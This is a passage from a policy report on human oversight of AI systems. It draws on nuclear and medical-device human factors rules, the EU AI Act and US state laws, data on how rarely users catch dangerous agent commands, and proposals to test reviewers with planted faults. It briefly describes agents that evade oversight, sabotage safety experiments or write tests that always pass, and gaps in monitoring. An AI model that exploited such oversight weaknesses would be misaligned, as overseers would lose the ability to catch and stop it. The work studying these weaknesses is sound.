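The FDA now treats an AI product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the human factors guidance covers it. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the company can update its model within agreed limits without applying again. This saves time, but as with the vehicle classifier, a more accurate version could still lead to worse results.

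### Defined uses and trained users

Both agencies begin with a product whose purpose is known. A pump's maker can list the critical tasks because a pump does one job. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot do this for the whole product, because one user may ask it to plan a holiday and the next to explain a blood test. But the developer can list the critical tasks for particular jobs that people do around the model, such as reviewing an alert about an agent or deciding whether to stop the agent.

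The nuclear process also assumes trained users, and the NRC licenses the operators as well as the plant. Under Part 53, individually licensed operators must take a requalification examination at least every 24 months, and their licenses expire after six years. A simulator test with licensed crews is informative because similar crews will run the plant. The FDA has no such control over a pump user such as a patient's husband, so the company has to make the pump safe for people with whatever skill and training they are likely to have. A human factors rule can therefore work without trained users, as long as the company can describe its users and recruit some of them for testing.

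| Feature | Needs a defined use? | Needs a trained user? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of earlier failures | No | No |
| List of critical tasks | Yes | No |
| Staffing analysis | Yes | Yes, or at least an assigned crew |
| Simulator test with pass marks | Yes | Yes, in the nuclear version |
| At least 15 people from each user group | Yes, to identify the groups | No |
| Testers who did not work on the design | No | No |
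| New test after a change to the user's task | Yes | No |
| Monitoring after release | Partly, to know what counts as a failure | No |
| Immediate shutdown | No | Partly, since somebody has to know when to use it |

Among the operators of frontier AI, the developer's own staff come closest to a control room crew. The developer assigns their jobs, can train them, and could have them practice responding to a misbehaving agent in a simulator. The nurses and loan officers who work for a deployer are more like the users of a medical device, except that the deployer often chooses how to use the model after the developer has finished it. The public is the hardest group to fit into either process, because chatbot users are too varied for a company to sort into a few groups and recruit 15 people from each.

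## What AI law and frontier AI developers now do about human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, is the closest AI law comes to the nuclear and medical rules. According to National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies were due to comply from August 2, 2026, but less than a week before then the EU postponed the date to December 2027.

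### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), a provider must design the system and its screens so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

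Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it misbehaves and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

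Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software tends to rank people with career breaks too low. Under Article 14 the company would have to enable recruiters to learn of this weakness, see what a score means and set the ranking aside. The Pentagon's testing guidance has similar concepts, such as boundary awareness and interpretability, but it calls for measuring them with typical operators. Article 14 includes no such test and no pass mark. Elsewhere the act requires a provider to document its assessment of the oversight measures a system needs. The company could base that assessment on a user study or on argument alone. It might put a warning about automation bias on the screen and argue that recruiters were now aware of the problem, whether or not the warning changed what they did.

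Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, criticize the act for concentrating on providers and on awareness of automation bias, and for doing too little about the design and working conditions that cause it. They want the technical standards that will accompany the act to draw on research into how people work with AI. The act does require deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle, so a deployer could appoint a well-trained reviewer and send them 40 alerts an hour.

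Article 14 seldom applies to frontier AI developers, because it covers them only if they sell a high-risk system. If a software company builds the ranking tool on a frontier developer's model, the software company is normally the provider and must design for oversight. The developer must give that company documentation on the model's capabilities and limits. The agents that a developer's staff use for AI research are not on the high-risk list. So the article mostly protects people affected by a deployer's workers, and does little about the developer's staff or the public using a chatbot.

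Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Those standards may matter more than Article 14 itself, because the article's word "effectively" could mean anything from a stop button to a simulator trial. The NRC's rule is similarly vague, and its review manual supplies the detail. In Spain, the AI supervisor AESIA has written a guideline on Article 14.

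One duty that concerns operators applies now. Providers and deployers must support the "AI literacy" of staff and others who run or use AI systems on their behalf. This duty is about training, which doesn't change the interface operators use.

### The laws on frontier models

Three newer sets of rules are aimed at frontier AI developers, but none requires a study of the people who supervise or use a model.

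| Rule | Status | Provisions nearest to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Lists the level of human oversight as a factor in a model's risk, and studies of how much a model helps people as one way to test it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight |
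| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

Developers of the most powerful models can use the EU code to show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for such models. The code gives some detail on how to evaluate a model and its safeguards. A developer that signs could study its alert reviewers as part of that work, but it could also fulfil the code's commitments by testing only the software.

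SB 53 applies more directly to oversight inside the company. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. The law lets developers largely decide what goes into their safety frameworks, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. California could therefore fine a company that broke a promise in its framework to test whether its reviewers could catch a misbehaving agent, but it could not fine a company for skipping that test if the company had never promised to do it.

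In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked at laws, standards and voluntary audit schemes. They knew of no published scheme that requires a frontier AI company to show that the responsible people understand what they are building before work can continue. They note that other industries have such rules, including the certification of nuclear operators, though engineers understand a reactor much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

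### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or play a meaningful part. In studies, people often defer to an algorithm that is wrong, override one that is right, and have trouble telling the two situations apart.

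Green thinks a rule of this kind can be worse than no rule, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that an official will check it, and then blame the official when the check fails. The tactical director in Iraq, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot destroyed a friendly F/A-18, was in a similar position. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a critic who has the same worry about the AI Act and says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

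Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a private company's coding agent, but the evidence requirement would suit both. The NRC already requires such evidence from anyone who wants to run a reactor.

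One reply to Green is that people do help in some conditions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But where the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both. This is a better argument for testing each arrangement than for giving up on oversight, and Green would probably agree.

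Another reply is that oversight has uses besides catching errors. Someone refused a loan may want a person who can hear an appeal and answer for the decision, even if that person catches few mistakes. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but not to rely on that person as a safeguard against errors.

The strongest objection to Green's proposal is that an agency that has to prove oversight works before using a tool will keep using its old method in the meantime, and unaided officials make errors too. The test should therefore compare supervised use of the tool with the method it would replace. The agency would also have to repeat the test as the model changes. Neither point justifies requiring oversight without ever checking that it works.

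### What people do with an agent's requests

Much of Green's evidence concerns officials who use forecasts or risk scores. Evidence is now appearing on people who supervise AI agents, and some of the most detailed comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it edited a file or ran a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, as users stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

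Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But about 62 percent of users have either switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Designers therefore can't assume that most users read every request.

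To test how well people catch a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier that approves or blocks each action, and it stopped 89 percent.

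| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows show how well testers backed up the check. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, testers caught six, or about 5 percent. Most of the commands they caught were ones the check would have stopped anyway. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

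Tiredness or habit made testers less likely to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed the same throughout. A short demonstration with a few friendly users would miss this kind of decline.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, and the result doesn't show how often the check blocked safe ones. Anthropic sells the product, and business customers who use the automatic mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, so the company had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

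Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something else, and users might still approve a dangerous plan. Even so, the contrast with requests to approve individual commands suggests that people judge better when asked one question about what they are trying to achieve than a hundred about individual commands. A human factors specialist would call this a question of function allocation.

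Anthropic changed the allocation by making the automated check the default. It deserves credit for measuring what its operators could do, finding that they could not do the job, and changing the product instead of sending them reminders. The new design still depends on people at the hardest moments. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then the user may not have looked at a command for hours, and the agent is repeatedly trying things that the check flags as risky. Patriot crews also had to step in after the computer had done the work for long periods. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment did not measure how well users take over from the check or review high-stakes changes.

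### Reviewing the code that AI writes

Developers' own staff also have to oversee AI output, and on a larger scale. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its projects in September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae reported in October. The amount of code added per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need over 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed.

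Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore, and note that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says people at Anthropic now manage the process only by exception. These are individual accounts, and practice probably varies between teams.

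Better measurements come from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed. The company reached the goal ten months later, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

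The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by having AI review changes. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to roughly 100. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, about 39 percent at first and 21 percent later. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments doubled. Reviewers who double their approvals without writing more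 comments are probably spending less time on each change, although an approval without comments may still follow a careful reading.

This did not obviously harm the company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after a change written by AI than to open a new feature. He and colleagues are cautious about concluding that much of the old human review was unnecessary, or that the automated reviewers were good enough. Their measures do not capture outages, hidden defects or code that becomes hard to maintain, and the study covers one firm that was unusually keen on AI.

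The result is also less reassuring for a frontier developer than for this firm, which makes customer support software. If an ordinary bug breaks a feature, customers complain and somebody reverses the change. If an agent subtly spoils a safety experiment or writes a test that always passes, there may be no visible failure to prompt a reversal, so low revert rates cannot show that reviewers would catch such faults.

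Reviewers may also be losing the knowledge they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), published by Anthropic, in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues' own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the volume of code grew. This finding supports their proposal that companies test staff understanding, so they have an interest in it, but it agrees with what He and colleagues saw inside a firm.

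### What the developers' safety documents test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework describing which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do when a model develops them. These frameworks naturally lead to tests of the model alone, such as whether it can break into a protected computer or finish a research task unaided. The system cards for new models contain many such results.

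Developers do run some tests with people, but they usually treat the participants as potential attackers or victims. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat, and compared the answers of those who had GPT-4 and the internet with the answers of those who had only the internet. In a small trial reported in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people with the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of people without it. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, and its researchers have recruited members of the public to test whether a model can change their beliefs or choices.

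These are controlled experiments, so the companies know how to recruit participants and measure how a model affects their performance. Anthropic's study of permission requests applied the same skills to supervision. Testing a developer's own reviewers would be easier in one respect, because the company already employs them. It would need to plant a misbehaving agent among ordinary ones and record how many reviewers noticed, how long they took and whether they stopped it.

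For internal work, the safety documents pay much more attention to software than to staff. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of its models, evaluations of that monitoring, classifiers that block actions, isolated training environments and the review of pull requests. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people step in to correct an agent. Bodkin and colleagues consider these figures the closest available proxy for how well staff understand the work. But a person may intervene because the output looks wrong without understanding why, and neither company has named a rate below which it would slow down.

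Developers have good habits that the older military programs lacked. They can see how people use a product within days of its release, as the permission figures show, and they often release features in stages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the automatic mode began as a research preview for customers on one business plan and was to reach larger organizations and programmers who connect to Claude directly later. In August 2026 it became the default for individuals and small teams, while large organizations could still choose.

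Staged release works best for faults that users notice and report. A person who reflexively approves a dangerous command doesn't know there is anything to report, and Anthropic needed an experiment to measure how often this happened. The staff who watch a developer's internal agents are also too few to produce as much data as users do.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and how it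 had trained the models, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

Jurkovic and colleagues had seen an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right about why the risk is low, keeping it low as models improve will depend more on the monitoring and on the people who read its alerts.

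The reviewers describe their review as fairly light, and it rested on that one document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Letting outsiders publish such criticism is more open than showing them nothing.

METR soon obtained much closer access, to judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But METR can only publish its opinion, and the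 company can redact the evidence, whereas NRC staff can see the full results of a control room test before they decide on a license and can refuse one.

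## What a human factors requirement for an AI developer could contain

Several groups have proposed stronger duties for AI developers. Most of these groups would benefit if their proposals became law, and they want to help different operators.

### Who has proposed what

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association with more than 3,000 members, recommended 11 "guardrails" in its 2025 submission, *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*. Under the four that would apply to all AI, developers would label AI output and its sources, label false content as fake, disclose biases and known limits, and accept liability for how their systems perform.

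The other seven apply to safety-critical uses such as driving, health care and power systems. HFES wants AI in these uses to explain its outputs, show how reliable it currently is, warn people in time to take over, and fall back to a safe state if it fails. Developers would have to test it in realistic conditions with representative users, and show that even inattentive operators could notice a failure and take control in time. They would also have to retrain operators after every update. An AI that works without an operator would need certification that it is at least as safe as an experienced, unimpaired person.

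Mica Endsley, who handles government relations for HFES, argued for the guardrails in Federal News Network's *The imperative of AI guardrails*. She is a former chief scientist of the Air Force and runs a company that does research, design and training on situation awareness. The guardrails would create work for that company and for HFES members. In a separate policy statement, HFES asks that specialists certified by its profession's board oversee all HSI work. These interests are a good reason to check whether a cheaper rule would do the same job, though they don't make the research behind the guardrails wrong. HFES's *FY 2026 Appropriations, New AI Action Plan, and Congressional Outlook* (2025) reports that the government included some of the society's comments in its AI Action Plan.

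The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming wrote its 2022 study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which funded it. The committee suggested that the laboratory adopt the Pentagon's human systems integration (HSI) practices and the Human Readiness Levels, study users in their real surroundings before and alongside technical tests, and keep monitoring how people and AI perform together after release. It also proposed an "AI maintenance workforce" to judge when a model needs retraining. These recommendations assume an organization that commands its operators, so they offer little guidance on how to compel a company. The HSI chapter also sets out nine research objectives, which would bring money to the committee's own field.

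Staff from Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped plan the workshop series recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology paid for the work. The proceedings report participants' views and make no recommendations.

Four proposals from 2026 deal with the developer's own staff, whom the HFES guardrails leave out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record defects in AI-written work, whether a person reviewed the work, and when someone found each defect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls on developers to apply established safety engineering methods to their internal use of AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts question staff about work they have approved. *Handoff at Frontier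 AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting known flaws in AI agents' work to see whether anyone catches them.

These researchers also have interests at stake. Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, which has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors and would be an obvious candidate to run the tests they propose. One of Bodkin's co-authors, Gillian Hadfield, has called for governments to license private organizations to check AI developers. Such organizations could carry out comprehension audits.

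### Eight parts of a requirement

A workable requirement could have eight parts. Each comes from a case in which that part helped or its absence did harm.

| Part | The duty | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cover each job in which a person has to catch or stop a model's serious mistake | The FDA's critical tasks |
| Responsible officer | Name one executive who answers for the work | Patriot, where nobody took charge of a problem that crossed several areas |
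| Management plan | Set staffing, workload and pass marks before the job begins | Fox, whose managers cut the crew before studying its work |
| Task analysis | Trace every step from the alert to the stopped agent | The F/A-18 shooting, where an order to get ready launched a missile |
| User test | Measure what ordinary reviewers catch | The NRC's simulator test with real crews |
| Independent check | Let outsiders choose the test and see all the results | The IVAS headset |
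| Power to delay | Hold a release until the developer fixes the problem | Nuclear licensing |
| Repeat | Test again when the reviewers' job changes | Patriot's upgrades |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, could serve as the trigger for a human factors requirement. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Size determines which companies the rule covers, and the FDA's idea of a critical task can determine which jobs it covers. Approving an agent's access to a live system would count as a critical task, while editing a press release that a model drafted would not. The duty should start when staff first use a model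 because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, some recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not yet released.

The 2008 law on HSI required the Pentagon to name a senior official for it, but Congress later removed that requirement. HFES wants such an official in every federal agency that buys systems for people to use. A similar officer in an AI company would need control over the number of reviewers and a say in releases. Without those powers, the officer would mainly take the blame, which Bodkin and colleagues, borrowing a term, call being a "moral crumple zone".

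The plan needs figures that an outsider can later compare with what happened, such as the number of alerts per reviewer, the time each alert takes and the share of faults the company expects reviewers to catch. It should also list the decisions that no AI agent may make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that people keep authority over large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. If a developer put these commitments in its published safety framework, California could fine it for breaking them.

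Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, that shows why the task analysis should cover what happens after an alert. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. The reviewer may have spent some of that time on sensible investigation. An analyst would ask what the reviewer had to find out, whose permission they needed and whether they could have paused the agent in the meantime. Outsiders are poorly placed to do this analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does not rank the hazards it identifies, because ranking them would require incident histories and review volumes that developers do not publish. It recommends that regulators consider requiring developers to disclose such operating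 figures regularly.

Other industries test their workers with planted cases. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and US clinical laboratories must process samples whose true results they do not know. Pistillo and colleagues could not find a comparable published test of the people who review AI agents' work. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after software has filtered and summarized the rest. Those 50 readings are the last check on the most worrying cases, so it is important to know how accurate they are.

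The test should record what reviewers do as well as what they notice, because a reviewer's doubts about a code change don't protect anyone if the reviewer approves it anyway. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

An outside body should choose the planted faults and send the results directly to the regulator. Otherwise a developer could pick easy faults, or redact the most informative results as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. Comprehension audits would test whether the people responsible understand what they approved, which planted faults cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors give short notice and question the team for perhaps 90 minutes, during which the team may not use AI to answer. If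 a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, auditors need to check 90 projects for the same chance.

The power to delay has to cover internal use as well as public releases, because AI agents can do serious damage inside a company before it releases anything. A regulator could also withhold a permission, such as the right to merge code without human approval, until reviewers pass the test. Bodkin and colleagues propose pausing any release that depends on work that fails an audit. The Army let Patriot's new software go ahead on promises of later fixes, and a rule that accepts such promises probably wouldn't work much better.

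The National Academies want user testing repeated before every software update, particularly one that changes what users see or how the system behaves. The NRC's criterion, a change that affects the operator's task, is narrower and easier to apply. An AI rule should also require a new test when the volume of work rises. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, which changed the job as much as a new screen would have.

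### An example with 200 code changes a day

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI agents at a developer submit 200 code changes a day and 1 percent of them, or two, are faulty. A careful review takes 15 minutes, so reviewing every change carefully would take 50 hours a day. The company's two reviewers work eight hours each, so they have 16 hours, or 4.8 minutes per change. Their workload, the time required divided by the time available, is a little over 3.

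If the changes they review contain two faults a day, reviewers who catch 70 percent of faults with careful review and 30 percent when they hurry would miss 150 faults over 250 working days when careful and 350 when hurried. In both cases, the company's records would show a human approval on every change.

Real reviewers probably have less time than the two in the example. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. At that rate, the example company would need 8 to 13 developers for the hurried version and 25 to 42 for the careful one. A 70 percent catch rate may also be too high. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54 percent of code reviews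 missed bugs in the changes they approved.

The company could hire more people or use an AI system to choose which changes its reviewers read. Two reviewers can read 64 changes carefully in 16 hours. Suppose the 64 changes the system chooses contain 80 percent of the faults.

| | Careful review of everything | Hurried review of everything | Careful review of 64 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per change | 15 | 4.8 | 15 |
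| Reviewer hours per day | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| Faults caught in the changes they read | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Faults missed per day | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.88 |

With the same staff, the selective method catches more faults than hurried review only if the 64 changes the system selects contain more than about 43 percent of the faults. If it chose at random, they would contain 32 percent, and the company would miss about 1.55 faults a day, more than with hurried review. A developer that relies on such a system should therefore have to measure how well it selects changes, as well as how well people review the ones it sends them.

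To measure the catch rate, an outside tester can plant faults whose location only the tester knows. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, with the usual 95 percent confidence, the number of planted faults needed is about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If reviewers catch 70 percent of planted faults (*p* = 0.7), planting about 81 faults (*n*) should measure that rate to within 10 points (*d* = 0.1). Getting within 5 points would take about 323. Planting only 20 would give a margin of about 20 points, which is enough to distinguish a team that catches 70 percent from one that catches 30.

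Planting 81 faults at two a day would take about eight weeks and would raise the share of faulty changes that reviewers see from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Planting them faster could make reviewers unusually alert. The tester would also have to remove every planted fault before it reached the company's real software.

Testers should count false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 percent. The experts in the *EduPanel* study objected to 10 percent of the AI's correct outputs. In the example, that rate would mean sending back about 20 good changes a day.

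### Four ways to make developers comply

A government could get developers to do this work through its purchasing, a licensing system, legal liability or voluntary standards.

| Lever | Operators it helps most | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | The agency's own staff | Before the agency buys | The product is usually finished by then |
| Licensing | The developer's staff, and others the law names | Before release or internal use | It needs a new law and an expert regulator |
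| Liability | Deployers' workers and the public | Mostly after harm | It is hard to prove that design caused a mistake |
| Voluntary standards | Whichever group the developer chooses | At any time | Nobody has to adopt them |

HFES wants every federal department to require HSI in all the systems it buys. This would need no new regulator, and an agency could score bids on HSI, as the Army did with Comanche. An agency also knows who will use a model, such as its caseworkers, and can test the model with them. But a purchasing rule would have little effect on how a developer supervises its own research agents, and a developer with enough other customers could decline to bid.

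Licensing could reach those agents, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The United States has taken some steps in this direction. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on the AI regulation principles of the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Pistillo and colleagues, two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries use emergency powers over AI. But a license lets a regulator act on a failed test before any harm occurs, whereas an emergency order comes after something has gone badly wrong.

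The drawback is delay, which could be long if the regulator had too few experts. A lighter version would let a developer go ahead after filing its test results unless the regulator objected within a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days. That would be weaker than nuclear licensing, but someone outside the company could still stop the developer from going ahead.

HFES supports liability because users often cannot understand an AI's limits, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for its failures. Liability would make the party that chose the design pay for its failures, which does not seem to have happened after the McCain collision. It needs no inspectors, and it would encourage developers to build better screens for a deployer's workers, who may be able to show that the product misled them. It would do much less about an agent that quietly spoils a safety experiment inside the developer's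 own company, where there might be nobody to bring a lawsuit. A developer might also respond by adding another approval button, so that someone else had formally agreed to every action.

Voluntary standards are quick to adopt, and specialists can revise them without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI are already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But Bodkin and colleagues note that its auditors check whether management processes exist and do not assess what staff understand. Standards from other industries don't fill this gap either. US bank regulators have mature guidance on the risks of statistical models, but their 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing fast.

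These measures work best in combination. A standard can contain the methods, such as how to plant faults and how many to use, and a law can require large developers to meet it. The NRC pairs a short rule with a long review manual in much the same way. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal center to write a standard for reporting how far companies have handed AI research to agents, and their draft includes tests of human reviewers. For the developer's own staff, only a law seems likely to provide the power to delay. Purchasing and liability can do more for people who use the finished product.

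### The objections to compulsion

A frontier model has no fixed operator, so a rule that asked for one task analysis per model would fail. The trigger avoids this problem by attaching the duty to a job, such as reviewing alerts or approving an agent's access. A developer knows who does those jobs in its own offices. It knows less about a deployer's workers, but it could test typical uses that it advertises and give deployers the results. This approach works least well for the public, since nobody can list everything people ask a chatbot. The HFES guardrails have a similar limit, since they apply user testing only to safety-critical uses.

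Developers release new versions every few weeks, so a full test that takes eight weeks cannot precede each one. Developers could run the planted-fault test continuously, so that they always have a recent catch rate, and save the full test for changes to the reviewers' job. At two faults a day, a quick check with 20 faults would take two weeks. HFES's demand for new training after every update looks excessive at this pace, because most updates change little for the operator. But a new model, like a better vehicle classifier, can make different mistakes without changing anything on the reviewer's screen. A company might then not realize that it needs a new test until the catch rate had fallen.

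The National Academies offer another way to reconcile speed with analysis. They cite advice that software teams start with a "sprint 0", a longer first stage for studying the work and the users' needs before the short development cycles begin. A developer would do most of the task analysis then and revise it as the job changed.

One objection is that companies will produce paperwork instead of better oversight, and the Pentagon's flexible rule is the best evidence for it. The main reason to build the requirement around the user test is that a measured catch rate is harder to fake than a plan. Companies could still game the test, though. In the *EduPanel* study, experts caught 55 percent of the largest planted errors and 29 percent of the smallest, so whoever chooses the errors largely determines the score. Reviewers may also be more careful when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues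 expect such tests to overstate how many real problems people catch. Having an independent tester plant a small, steady number of errors reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

Human factors specialists who understand AI research are scarce, but a rule limited to frontier developers might need only dozens of them, because there are few such developers and one team could design a test for several companies. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), which describes itself as the largest professional body in its field, has only a few thousand members, and probably few of them know how AI research works. HFES has backed a bill to address a shortage of people who work on trustworthy AI. Bodkin and colleagues add that independent organizations with deep expertise in frontier AI are new and few, and that they depend on developers' cooperation. Requiring HFES's preferred certificate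 for everyone who oversees the work would be a mistake, because it would shrink an already small pool.

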